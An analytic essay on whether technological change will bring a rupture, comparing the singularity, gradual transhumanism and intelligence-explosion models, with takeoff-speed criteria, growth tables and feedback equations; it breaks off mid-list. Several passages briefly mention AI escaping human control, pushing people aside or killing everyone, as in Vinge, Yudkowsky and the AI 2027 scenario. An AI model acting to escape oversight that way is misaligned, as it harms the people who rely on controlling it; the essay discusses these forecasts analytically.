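# Continuity and rupture in forecasts of technological change: the singularity, gradual transhumanism and Nikolas Rose's argument

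## Background: two forecasts and a doubt about both

The technological singularity is a forecast period in which technological change, usually driven by machine intelligence, outruns human control or prediction. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome human biological limits, such as ageing and limited intelligence. The same writers often accept both ideas, but only the singularity is a forecast. Transhumanism is a view about what is permissible and good, so a person could hold it while expecting every attempt at enhancement to fail. But transhumanists generally expect medicine, genetics and computing to bring longer lives and better minds, and some expect this to happen gradually, without sudden upheaval. This forecast of gradual change competes with the singularity. Other writers doubt that the present is a turning point at all.

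### The word "singularity"

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function stops behaving in the usual way. For example, the function 1/x has no value at x = 0 and grows without limit in magnitude as x approaches 0. Near an essential singularity, a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so it has no limit there, not even an infinite one.

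The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the term "singularity" to history in a memorial article for his friend John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and modern computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how accelerating technology and the changes it makes in human life gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. He did not mention intelligent machines in that sentence. Later writers usually credit the word to von Neumann, but Ulam was summarising a conversation he did not date, and he did not make clear which of them chose the term.

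One page later Ulam remarks that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation", which in mathematics means extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined. A function cannot be extended in this way to an essential singularity. If Ulam meant the term strictly, his remark was more about the failure of extrapolation than about speed. Ulam also records that most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War were correct, but that the calamity he thought extremely likely soon afterwards never came.

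Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing in 1951 expecting that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. The statistician I. J. Good had outlined a mechanism for this by 1959 and described it in full in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, starting an "intelligence explosion" in which each improvement speeds up the next. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good was hopeful enough to write that human survival depended on building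 the machine early. He declined to guess on what principles the later machines would work, because other machines would design them.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge put the word and the mechanism together. For Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA sponsored, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the event, and without it accelerating technology would produce only a glut of riches that nobody properly absorbed. He saw four ways to get there:

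- a computer that "wakes up" with more than human intelligence;
- a large computer network that does so together with its users;
- a link between person and computer so close that the user counts as superhuman;
- a biological improvement of the human brain.

Vinge based his expectation of great speed on an analogy. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out possibilities in their heads. A mind that ran such trials faster still would have roughly the same advantage over humans that humans have over animals. Vinge admitted that he could offer only analogies for what would follow the singularity. He also described how he might be wrong. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, hardware performance would level off before superhuman intelligence emerged, and the result would be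 a golden age but also the end of progress.

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, brought the idea to its largest audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). In the first book he added many trend lines, mostly of exponential growth in computing and related technologies, and used them to predict a singularity in 2045. He kept that date in the second. In both books he also predicts that humans will merge with their machines, which connects the singularity to transhumanism.

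### Transhumanism from Huxley to Bostrom

According to the usual story, the biologist Julian Huxley, the first director-general of UNESCO, coined "transhumanism" in 1957. But Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, found the word in a private note of 11 February 1951. Huxley wanted a better name for an outlook he had called first scientific humanism and then evolutionary humanism. He drew on T. S. Eliot's play *The Cocktail Party*, where a character speaks of the process by which the human is "transhumanised", and proposed the new word as a name for "the religion of the future". He used it publicly that April in a lecture in Washington. Others had already used the word in different senses. The French engineer Jean Coutrot, for example, wrote of *transhumanisme* in 1937, meaning a union of existing humanisms.

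Huxley's proposals look modest beside Vinge's. Huxley's *Transhumanism* (2015), a reprint of the 1957 essay that made the word known, describes humanity as the newly appointed managing director of evolution, a post it cannot refuse. The means he lists are education, a better social environment, a policy on population growth and techniques of spiritual development, with no mention of thinking machines. His formula was "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Yet the essay closes by promising that human life will one day differ from ours as much as ours differs from the life of Peking Man, a human ancestor who lived hundreds of thousands of years ago. Transhumanism therefore combined a gradual method with a radical outcome from the beginning.

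Huxley's programme also had a darker side. He served the Eugenics Society for decades and was its president from 1959 to 1962. The historian Alison Bashford, whose work Dunér discusses, sees clear continuity between his project and present-day transhumanism. The one real difference she sees is the place each gives to the individual.

Max More, the philosopher who gave the modern movement its first systematic statement, does not accept Huxley as its founder. More argues in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* that Huxley never developed the idea into a philosophical position, and that his use of the word came to light years after the movement had coined it again in a 1990 essay by More. Dunér answers that Huxley helped to form the way of thinking as well as the word. The dispute matters little for comparing forecasts, because Huxley and More both treat human nature as unfinished and want people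 to take charge of what it becomes.

The aims are clearer in the modern versions. The movement's own FAQ, which More quotes, defines transhumanism by the goals of eliminating ageing and greatly enhancing people's intellectual, physical and psychological capacities. Transhumanists want longer life, greater intelligence and greater well-being. A being who had all three to a high degree would be posthuman, meaning a descendant or creation of humans whose capacities far exceed the present human range. More's posthumans would not suffer from disease, ageing or inevitable death, though he expects them to face other troubles. He insists that progress is possible and desirable but not inevitable, and he describes improvement as a continual process that never reaches perfection.

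The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) traces the movement to the Enlightenment's trust in science and critical reason, and further back to a wish for new capacities that is as old as the human species. It also covers the singularity, as one topic among several.

### Why the two come apart

A singularity could happen and still defeat every transhumanist aim, including longer life and better thinking, if it produced a machine that pushed people aside. Vinge doubted that the kind of machine Good described would be a human tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He counted the physical extinction of humanity among the possible outcomes, and thought it might not be the most frightening one.

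Enhancement without a singularity is just as coherent. Bostrom reported in 2005 that some transhumanists thought a singularity likely, while others thought it more probable that artificial intelligence would never bring any very sudden and dramatic change. Bostrom also writes, in the abstract to *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, that transhumanism does not depend on the feasibility of superintelligence, molecular nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) or uploading (moving a mind into a computer). A drug that delayed ageing by five years, for example, would serve a transhumanist aim but provide almost no evidence about whether machines will run out of control.

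The two ideas overlap. In two of Vinge's four routes, the close link with computers and the improved brain, the superhuman intelligence is an enhanced person, so a singularity reached by either route would also be a transhumanist success. Vinge expected amplifying human intelligence to be much easier than building a mind from nothing, because in humans the hardest development problems have already been solved. Present evidence suggests the opposite, since machines now prove hard theorems while the people who use them have the same brains as before.

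Kurzweil avoids the choice by predicting that humans and machines will merge. In his books, people connect their brains to computers and do more and more of their thinking outside the skull, so the rapidly growing intelligence is partly their own. Whether anything has then escaped *human* control depends on whether the merged beings still count as human. This makes his forecast attractive and harder to test than Good's or Vinge's.

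### Rose's doubt and the state of AI in 2026

Nikolas Rose is a British sociologist who has spent much of his career studying biomedicine, including genetics, psychiatry and brain science, and how it shapes the way people think of themselves. He takes the changes in these fields seriously but doubts that we are on the verge of a new age. Rose was writing about medicine and the life sciences and made no claim about superintelligent machines, so applying his doubt to the singularity extends his argument.

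The dispute concerns real developments. Haug (2016) observed in *Engineering humans*, a cultural history of enhancement technology, that human enhancement had moved from fiction into serious discussion over the previous twenty years. Machine intelligence has since gone beyond discussion into daily use, with more than a billion people using AI as of December 2026. The strongest systems work as agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, alone or in large teams. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also solved famous open problems in mathematics, and in November 2026 it played a part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859. At the leading AI companies, it writes most of the code and does a growing share of the research. Machines therefore already help design machines,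 although Good's argument begins from a machine that far surpasses people at this work. Methods for keeping such systems to human intentions remain imperfect.

Some people who build these systems say that the singularity has arrived. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", and in October Jack Clark, a co-founder of its rival Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that it had begun that year. Both have an interest in their product being seen as important, which is a reason for some caution. The larger difficulty is that the word is used for different things. Altman also said that the transition was part of one exponential curve, without a single decisive tipping point, whereas Vinge expected the change to throw away all the previous rules, "perhaps in the blink of an eye". A person could accept Altman's description while rejecting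 Vinge's.

Gradual change can bring people to a condition their grandparents would not recognise, while a sudden jump in what machines can do may leave illness, property and government much as they were for years. A longer human life might be a great change in degree but not in kind. Two questions therefore need to be settled together: whether the evidence favours the singularity or the step-by-step fulfilment of transhumanist aims, and in what sense either would be a break with the past.

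## What would count as a break

People who forecast a rupture claim that the future will break with the past, but they often don't say in what respect. Four kinds of break need separate names, because evidence for one may not be evidence for another. Continuity also means something different for each.

- Level: a measured quantity jumps well above its trend. If the record speed for a vehicle usually rises by 10% a year, and a new vehicle goes 2.6 times as fast as the last record-holder, ten years of progress have arrived at once. Continuity means that the quantity stays near its trend line, however steep the line is.
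- Growth rate: the quantity begins to grow at a lastingly different rate. Continuity means that the old rate persists, or that it goes on changing in the way it was already changing.
- Predictability: people living before the change can say nothing useful about what comes after it. Continuity means that their methods of forecasting go on working about as well, or as badly, as before.
- Kind: a new kind of being or society comes into existence. Continuity means that the same sorts of people, institutions and purposes persist, perhaps with far more powerful tools.

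A jump in level, a change in growth rate, unpredictability and a change in kind can occur separately. A drug that added five years to every life would make life expectancy jump, but might not change how fast it rose afterwards. An economy whose growth rate moved from 3% to 6% would look almost normal in the first year, but after fifty years it would be more than four times as large as it would otherwise have been. Share prices are unpredictable every day, and nobody considers that a break in history. A change in kind can also be very slow, as when apes became human without any generation differing much from its parents.

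### What singularity forecasters claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who helped to found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained in a 2007 essay on its blog that people were mashing several distinct theses into "Singularity paste". He separated three schools of thought and gave each a core claim and a strong claim.

The accelerating change school, in which he placed Kurzweil, holds that technological change feeds on itself, so people who judge by their own lifetimes expect too little of the future. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when AI will arrive. This is mostly a claim of continuity, because a quantity that doubles every two years has the same growth rate throughout. No date on such a curve is special, so a forecaster who names a year for the singularity must base it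 on something besides the curve's shape.

Vinge represents the event horizon school. Its core claim is that humans have been the cleverest beings on the planet for a hundred thousand years, and that once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will be different in kind and stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict a world run by minds cleverer than their own, just as a person could not know where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move without playing chess at its level.

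Yudkowsky put Good and himself in the third school, the intelligence explosion. Its core claim is Good's feedback loop, extended to any mind that technology improves, human or machine. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits. Strictly, this is a break in growth rate, but if the whole process took a week, yearly measurements would show a jump in level.

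The three core claims support one another, as Yudkowsky points out, while the strong claims tend to conflict. Extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI and on to 2099 contradicts both of the other schools. Vinge's followers would object that such a prediction is impossible, and Good's that progress would by then be much faster than the old curve. A good record for Kurzweil's trend lines would therefore not support every kind of singularity. If the lines stayed accurate after machines had overtaken people, that would count against the other two strong claims.

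The computer scientist Amnon Eden was more hopeful of finding a common meaning. After several years of work with advocates and critics, Eden (2016) concluded in *The Singularity Controversy* that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share three features: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration is a change in growth rate, although the accounts differ about what is growing (computation per dollar, economic output, intelligence itself). Superintelligence is mainly a change in kind, since Eden means intellects so far beyond ours that IQ scores would be meaningless.

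The word "discontinuity" is ambiguous. Eden explains it chiefly by comparison with the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary beyond which an outside observer can see nothing, which makes it a matter of predictability. He also suggests that a graph of average IQ might show a jump in level. But he allows the discontinuity to last anywhere from a few hours to several decades, and one lasting decades could look smooth on a graph.

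Because Eden requires all three marks, a person can expect superintelligent machines and still reject the singularity. The physicist Eric Chaisson does roughly this. He compares galaxies, living things and aircraft by the rate of energy flow per unit of mass, and finds acceleration throughout. In the passage that Eden quotes, he accepts that something beyond sentient beings may come next, but sees no reason to think that, on a cosmic scale, this step would be more important than the earlier appearances of complex systems. Chaisson and Vinge could agree about every coming event and still disagree about whether it was a rupture, which suggests that part of the dispute is about which scale to use.

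### Change without jumps can be very fast

In mathematics, a quantity changes continuously if its change over an interval can be made as small as one likes by making the interval short enough. A continuous change can still be arbitrarily steep. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where points a millimetre apart have nearly the same height even though the face is steep. He was discussing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Forecasters had been calling this kind of scenario a "slow takeoff". Max More's "surge", a rapid but finite passage through stages to a posthuman condition, is also fast without being a jump.

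Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave "slow takeoff" a testable definition. Takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period that ends before any one-year doubling begins (discussed in Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. The four-year period has to end first because, barring an earlier slump, output that doubles in one year has also at least doubled over the four years ending with that one.

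If output doubles in *n* years at a steady rate, the annual growth rate is 2^(1/*n*) − 1. For the present rate, the International Monetary Fund forecast in October that the world economy would grow by 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

| Time for world output to double | Annual growth rate | Multiple of the 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|
| about 23 years | 3.1% | 1 |
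| 8 years | 9.1% | 3 |
| 4 years | 18.9% | 6 |
| 2 years | 41.4% | 13 |
| 1 year | 100% | 32 |

So "slow" takeoff involves a world economy growing six times as fast as it does now. Growth need not be steady within the four years. It could run at 5%, 10%, 20% and 45% in successive years, and then at 100%. Output would slightly more than double over the first four years, so this world would pass Christiano's test, even though it went from near-normal growth to an annual doubling in five years. Most people living through it would call it a rupture, and they would be right about the growth rate. Christiano's criterion excludes a leap over the intermediate speeds, which he described as growth that accelerates from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%.

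Yudkowsky did not accept even that description of his view. He expected the economy to grow at about 5% a year until a superintelligence abruptly killed everyone, with no period of 3,000% growth. He also objected more generally that some step in a process is always continuous, which tells people little about the effects. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, it was almost critical but not almost as useful. Chimpanzees have most of what makes a human brain, but nowhere near a tenth of the human effect on the planet. Christiano had already replied to the chimpanzee example that evolution was not selecting apes for usefulness, whereas AI developers want useful systems and should therefore improve usefulness steadily. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point, since the example still shows that a small change in design can produce a very broad gain in ability.

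The disagreement is about whether the effects of AI grow roughly in step with its abilities or depend on crossing a threshold. Smooth progress in the laboratory will produce smooth change outside it in the first case, but can lead to a sudden jump in the second.

Christiano's criterion can fail for a more ordinary reason, without any threshold. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a forum post, points out that AI could develop gradually and still be too small a part of the economy to matter until shortly before it dominated. Suppose AI now produces 2% of world output and grows tenfold every year, as it has for some time, while everything else grows at 3%. Total growth is then about 3% and 5% in the last two years, and 21% and 151% in the next two. Output more than doubles in the final year, after rising only 35% over the preceding four. The world fails the test for a slow takeoff, even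 though AI output grew at the same rate throughout.

World output is therefore a reasonable measure of only one sort of rupture. In 2026 machines were proving famous theorems while the world economy grew at an ordinary pace, so someone who watched only output would have noticed very little.

### "A+" and "not A"

We cannot tell from growth figures whether the beings at the end of the process are still people. In *The discipline and the normative deficit*, the philosopher David Edward Rose (whose work is unconnected with Nikolas Rose's argument about biomedicine) distinguishes between saying that humans were A and are now A+ and saying that humans were A and are now not A. He associates the first statement with transhumanism, which holds that humans develop into posthumans along a single scale, as apes developed into humans. He associates the second with posthumanism, a family of views in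 which the successor is something other than human. He describes only the second as a rupture.

A long enough series of additions to A may produce something that is not A. A person who lived to 150 would presumably be A+. It is harder to classify someone who lived for ten thousand years, shared memories with forty others and could not follow a conversation at human speed, even if every alteration on the way was small. Rose's own example has this difficulty, because humans evolved from apes gradually, but few people describe themselves as apes with additions. Without an agreed list of what makes a being human, "A+" and "not A" might describe the same history.

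David Roden, another philosopher, avoids the list. His 2014 book *Posthuman Life* defends what he calls the disconnection thesis. He uses the term Wide Human for the whole system of people and the things that work for them, including tools, cities, institutions and domestic animals. A being is posthuman in his sense if it descends from this system but has ceased to belong to it as a result of technical alteration, or if it descends from such a being. It ceases to belong when it becomes independent enough to stop functioning as part of the system. Descent need not be biological, so a robot that people or their robots built counts as a descendant.

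This differs from the usual meaning of "posthuman", which depends on capacities alone. A woman of 300 with a perfect memory who still worked in a hospital and paid taxes would be posthuman in that sense but not disconnected. A colony of fairly unintelligent machines would be disconnected if it mined its own metal, built its own replacements and had no further dealings with people. Present AI systems are far from disconnected, because people build and power the computers they run on and use the systems for human purposes.

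John Danaher, who discussed the book for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, distinguishes this possibility from what transhumanists hope for. Transhumanists generally want more of the attributes humanists already prize, such as reason and autonomy, but Roden's successors might have no use for them. In Danaher's example, a society that had merged into a hive mind might lack the separate individuals on whom many present values depend.

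Disconnection is the clearest available account of a break in kind, and it has the advantage of not depending on speed. The ties to the system might go one at a time over a century, with no jump in any measured quantity and no unusual growth. But many would find it hard to accept that, on Roden's account, people could change themselves almost beyond recognition without a break occurring, so long as they stayed inside the system.

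### The industrial revolution as a test case

We can test these distinctions on the industrial revolution. In a short blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued that the singularity has already happened. "We call it 'the industrial revolution'", he wrote, and it was over by the end of 1918. He called this a "semi-crank pet notion", but the argument is serious. He listed what people expect of a singularity and found each item in the industrial revolution: unpredictable exponential growth in technology, a disorienting transformation of human life, the end of old limits of distance and time, and the fusion of people with machines. He also found inhuman intelligences, or something close to them, in markets and bureaucracies, vast systems that process information without caring about the people inside them.

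Shalizi's best numerical support is the growth rate. In the historical estimates collected in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, world output took about 300 years to double after 1300, a growth rate of 0.23% a year. The rate forecast for 2026 is about thirteen times higher. But AI Impacts, a research group, was using those estimates to look for past cases that fail Christiano's test, in which output doubled over some period without ever having doubled before over a period four times as long. It found only two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, and one of those rests on very sparse records. The industrial revolution is not among them. There is a rupture in growth rate if we compare only 1300 and 2026, but the economy passed through the intermediate speeds on the way. The level of world output did not jump either, though some narrower measures did,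 such as the speed at which a message could cross an ocean.

Whether industrialisation was a change in kind depends on whether one is looking at societies or at beings. A country of factories, railways and salaried officials is arguably a different sort of society from one of villages and lords, but its people were the same sort of animal as their great-grandparents. Its markets and bureaucracies did not disconnect in Roden's sense either, since they are made of people and would stop if those people stopped working.

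Not everyone would accept Shalizi's use of the word "singularity". Makrehchi (2025), an engineer who compares AI with nuclear technology, industrialisation and fifty years of computing, argues that no past transition was a strict singularity, because new norms and institutions eventually made each of them governable. This is a fair point about control, but one of those institutions was modern bureaucracy, which Shalizi includes in his list of monsters and so sees as part of what got out of control.

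Vinge (2010) maintained that the singularity would be qualitatively different from advances such as the industrial revolution. His definition required superhuman intelligence, whereas human minds did all the inventing in the nineteenth century, however strange the results. In place of superhuman intelligence, Shalizi's checklist has systems that he admits "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence".

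In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2025) keeps the argument but drops its end date. He proposes that we are living in a "Slow Singularity", in which mechanised work, electricity, the computer and now AI are successive rounds of one transformation. He offers this as an alternative to two well-known positions from the same year. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes AI speeding up its own development and escaping human control within a few years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect slow adoption, as with electricity. Farrell agrees with them that adoption is slow, but thinks "normal" is the wrong word for it. He argues that it is slow because people must reorganise their societies, and they fight over how to do so.

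The revision makes the thesis more plausible, but it also weakens the claim of rupture. An upheaval that has lasted more than two centuries, with no end in sight, is hard to tell apart from modern life. If there was a break, it came before anyone now living was born, and AI continues what it started. Farrell and Shalizi come close to saying this in their essay *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), where they describe AI as "another stage in the Long Industrial Revolution".

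Much then depends on their further claim that it is a category error to treat large AI models as self-motivated agents in the making. They compare the models to libraries, languages, markets and bureaucracies. If that is right, AI can no more leave the human system than a stock exchange can. This position was hard to hold by the end of 2026, when AI agents were carrying out long pieces of work with little supervision, which libraries do not do. Those agents were still doing jobs that people had assigned, though, and that is a long way from disconnection.

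### A horizon that moves with the observer

The industrial revolution most resembles Vinge's singularity in how hard it was to predict. Hardly anyone in 1750 could have given a useful account of 1900. But each generation in between could see some way ahead, and the limit of what people could foresee receded as they went forward, like a sailor's horizon, so nobody ever reached it.

Suppose people can make useful predictions about the next *h* years, so their prediction horizon lies *h* years ahead. If *h* is always 20, the horizon was 2013 for someone in 1993 and is 2046 for someone in 2026. It moves forward one year each year, and nothing in particular happens on the dates it passes. Such a horizon is a fact about forecasting, and it seems wrong to call it a break in history. Vinge's wall exists only if *h* shrinks by about a year every year, so that the horizon stays at the same date.

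Vinge supplied a little evidence that the distance people can see into the future was shrinking. In 1993 he said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. In 2010 he kept to those dates and thought that nobody yet knew more about the world that would follow. If the singularity were like an ordinary horizon, one would expect to see some of what lay beyond it after approaching it for seventeen years. But this is weak evidence, because it is one man's report about a future he had always held to be unknowable.

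The Deep Blue argument does not show that prediction would fail completely either. A weak player cannot predict a strong chess program's moves, but can predict with great confidence that it will win. Similarly, people might be unable to foresee what a superintelligence would invent and still be right that it would obey the laws of physics, need energy, and achieve most of its goals. Predictability depends on the question, since some questions are already hopeless and some might remain easy after any singularity.

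An intermediate case may matter most in practice. The forecasting horizon could keep moving with the observer but come much closer, say from twenty years to two, and stay there. No one would reach a point where prediction failed altogether, and no date would divide one age from the next. It would still be a lasting break in predictability, because medical training, power stations and pensions all require people to forecast more than two years ahead.

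## The argument for an intelligence explosion

The forecasting horizon would draw closer in this way if each year of research brought more change than the year before. The main reason to expect that is Good's feedback loop. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from his ultraintelligent machine, a word that passes over several steps. The philosopher David Chalmers set the steps out in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He distinguished AI at the human level, AI more intelligent than any person, and AI as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that the first would come within centuries and that the others would follow soon afterwards, unless something prevented it. In a form that is easier to test, the argument has four premises:

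1. AI will reach the human level, at least in the skills that AI research needs.
2. AI at that level can design better AI.
3. Each improvement makes a further one possible, quickly enough that progress speeds up.
4. Nothing stops the process before AI is far beyond human intelligence.

### Objections and replies

Doubts about premise 1 now centre on judgement. Developers train AI largely on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, but a researcher must also decide which problems deserve the effort. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, included some tasks that require such judgement in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows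 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Chalmers answers general doubts about human-level AI by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so engineers, who have some, should be able to produce it too. This is a good reason to think such a machine is possible, but it doesn't show when one will be built or that training on checkable problems will be enough.

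A company can run as many copies of an AI program as its computers allow. This answers another objection to premise 2, that a machine as able as one good researcher would add only one researcher to work that has taken thousands of people many years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, estimates that the number of AI workers the world's computers could run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year. A factor of 2.5 comes from more computing power and a factor of ten from programs needing less of it to run. Chalmers added the condition that people must have built the AI by a method they can extend. Parents produce human-level intelligence, for example, but knowing how to have children does not help anyone to have cleverer ones. AI developers' methods easily meet this condition, since better algorithms and more computing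 power have kept producing better systems.

Most of the dispute is about premise 3. Chalmers supported it by assuming that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If this is false, a machine 10% better than its makers might design one only 5% better than itself, which designs one 2.5% better, and so on. The machines would then keep improving without ever getting more than about 21% better than the original makers.

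Another philosopher, David Thorstad, argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that defenders of the explosion have given little evidence for the growth their argument requires. He thinks the claim that intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate is extraordinary and needs a great deal of support, and that the record is evidence against it. Ideas become harder to find as a field matures. Keeping up Moore's law, for example, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Performance also tends to rise much more slowly than computing power. Chess programs gain a roughly constant number of rating points each time their computing power doubles.

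The chip industry's record is less damaging to the argument than it looks, because chip makers had to find and hire those extra researchers, while AI that improves itself supplies its own. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many artificial researchers, so the workforce grows as ideas get harder to find. Premise 3 then depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. Thorstad is right, though, that neither Good nor Chalmers had data that could settle this.

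As for premise 4, Chalmers himself listed obstacles that could stop the process early, and *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012), a computer scientist's reply to Chalmers, discusses them. Intelligence might have an upper limit, or research might get stuck at a design that no small change can improve. A disaster might intervene, or people might choose not to continue. Hutter and Chalmers both thought this last possibility the most likely, though not very likely. Hutter also expected the laws of physics to rule out infinite computation in a finite time. But he pointed out that present computers are so far from the physical limits that the process could stop at those limits and still transform the world. Physics is therefore hardly an objection to a finite explosion.

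### What exactly explodes

Hutter mainly objected that nobody had said what was supposed to explode. Chalmers had argued, without defining intelligence, that some abilities that go with it might amplify themselves. To show why this matters, Hutter took up an argument Yudkowsky made in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and that AI running on those computers takes over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. The times for all the doublings, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ..., add up to four years.

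In this account, speed becomes infinite but intelligence does not increase. A researcher running a million times faster than a human would finish a forty-year career in about 21 minutes, but would make the same mistakes. Hutter also asked who would notice an intelligence explosion. If a whole simulated society sped up uniformly, its members would feel no change. Outsiders would soon be unable to follow what was happening, and might not recognise it as intelligent, because perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. If neither group experiences an intelligence explosion, it is unclear whether one has happened.

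This last puzzle matters less for forecasting, since outsiders can count the resulting theorems, medicines and machines. The demand for a definite quantity is more serious. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses algorithmic efficiency, which researchers can measure. It is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a system to a given level of ability. By one simple measure, the cost of matching the language model GPT-2, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

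The choice has a drawback, because efficiency could explode even if most useful abilities did not. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow skill of improving algorithms from the broad skills that the rest of the economy needs, and only the narrow skill has to feed back into AI research. AI might therefore become extremely good at training AI more efficiently but remain mediocre at, say, running a hospital.

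### The feedback equation

Let *A* be the level of AI software in this sense, and suppose that AI does all the research and the stock of computers stays fixed. A simple model of the loop is

dA/dt = *c* × *A*^(1+*d*)

where dA/dt is the speed at which *A* rises. The constant *c* sets the initial pace, and *d* determines how the pace responds to progress. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *c* × *A*^*d*. If *d* is zero, the growth rate never changes and *A* grows exponentially. If *d* is positive, the growth rate rises with *A*, and if *d* is negative, it falls.

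Each doubling takes 2^(−*d*) times as long as the one before. For *d* = 0.2 this factor is about 0.871, and for *d* = −0.2 it is about 1.149. Starting from a first doubling of six months, which is within the range of recent estimates, the next four take the following times in months:

| Doubling | *d* = 0.2 | *d* = 0 | *d* = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Second | 5.22 | 6.00 | 6.89 |
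| Third | 4.55 | 6.00 | 7.92 |
| Fourth | 3.96 | 6.00 | 9.09 |
| Fifth | 3.45 | 6.00 | 10.45 |
| Total for a 32-fold rise | 23.18 | 30.00 | 40.35 |

The three cases are hard to tell apart early on. Two doublings take 11.2 months with *d* = 0.2 and 12.9 months with *d* = −0.2, a difference too small for most measurements of AI progress to detect. But twenty doublings, a millionfold rise, take 3.6 years with *d* = 0.2 and about 50 years with *d* = −0.2.

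With a positive *d* the formula also gives a date at which *A* becomes infinite. Let *A* start at 1. Dividing the equation by *A*^(1+*d*) and integrating gives

*A*^(−*d*) = 1 − *c* × *d* × *t*

The right-hand side reaches zero at *t* = 1/(*c* × *d*), when *A* becomes infinite. *A* reaches 2, completing its first doubling, at *t* = (1 − 2^(−*d*))/(*c* × *d*), so the time until *A* becomes infinite is the first doubling time divided by 1 − 2^(−*d*). For *d* = 0.2 and a first doubling time of 6 months, that is 6/0.1294, or about 46 months after the start. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with size. For *d* = −0.2, the same integration gives *A* = (1 + 0.2 × *c* × *t*)^5, which keeps rising forever but is finite at every *t*.

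No real quantity would follow the formula all the way to infinity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts humans' learning efficiency at very roughly 100,000 times that of current language models. Closing this gap would take about 17 doublings, or 42 months with *d* = 0.2. If human efficiency were the ceiling, growth would stop about four months before the formula reaches infinity, though according to the same paper the true ceiling is probably much higher.

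The size of *d* matters as well as its sign. With *d* = 0.01 there is still a finite date, but it comes after 72 years, and by then many other things would have changed.

### What sets *d*

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, two economists, take *d* apart. In their model, software improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ × *A*^φ × *F*(*K*, *L*)^λ

where θ is a constant, *K* is the computing power available for experiments, *L* is research labour by people or AI, and *F* combines the two into research effort. The exponent φ describes what past progress does to present research. When it is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for waste when many researchers work at once, since some of them will duplicate each other's work.

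The remaining question is how far labour can replace computing power, and economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. When AI does the research on a fixed stock of machines, labour *L* rises in step with *A*, and three cases follow:

- If σ is above 1, clever planning can make up for missing experiments, and *d* = φ + λ − 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, computing power keeps a fixed weight γ in research effort, and *d* = φ + (1 − γ)λ − 1.
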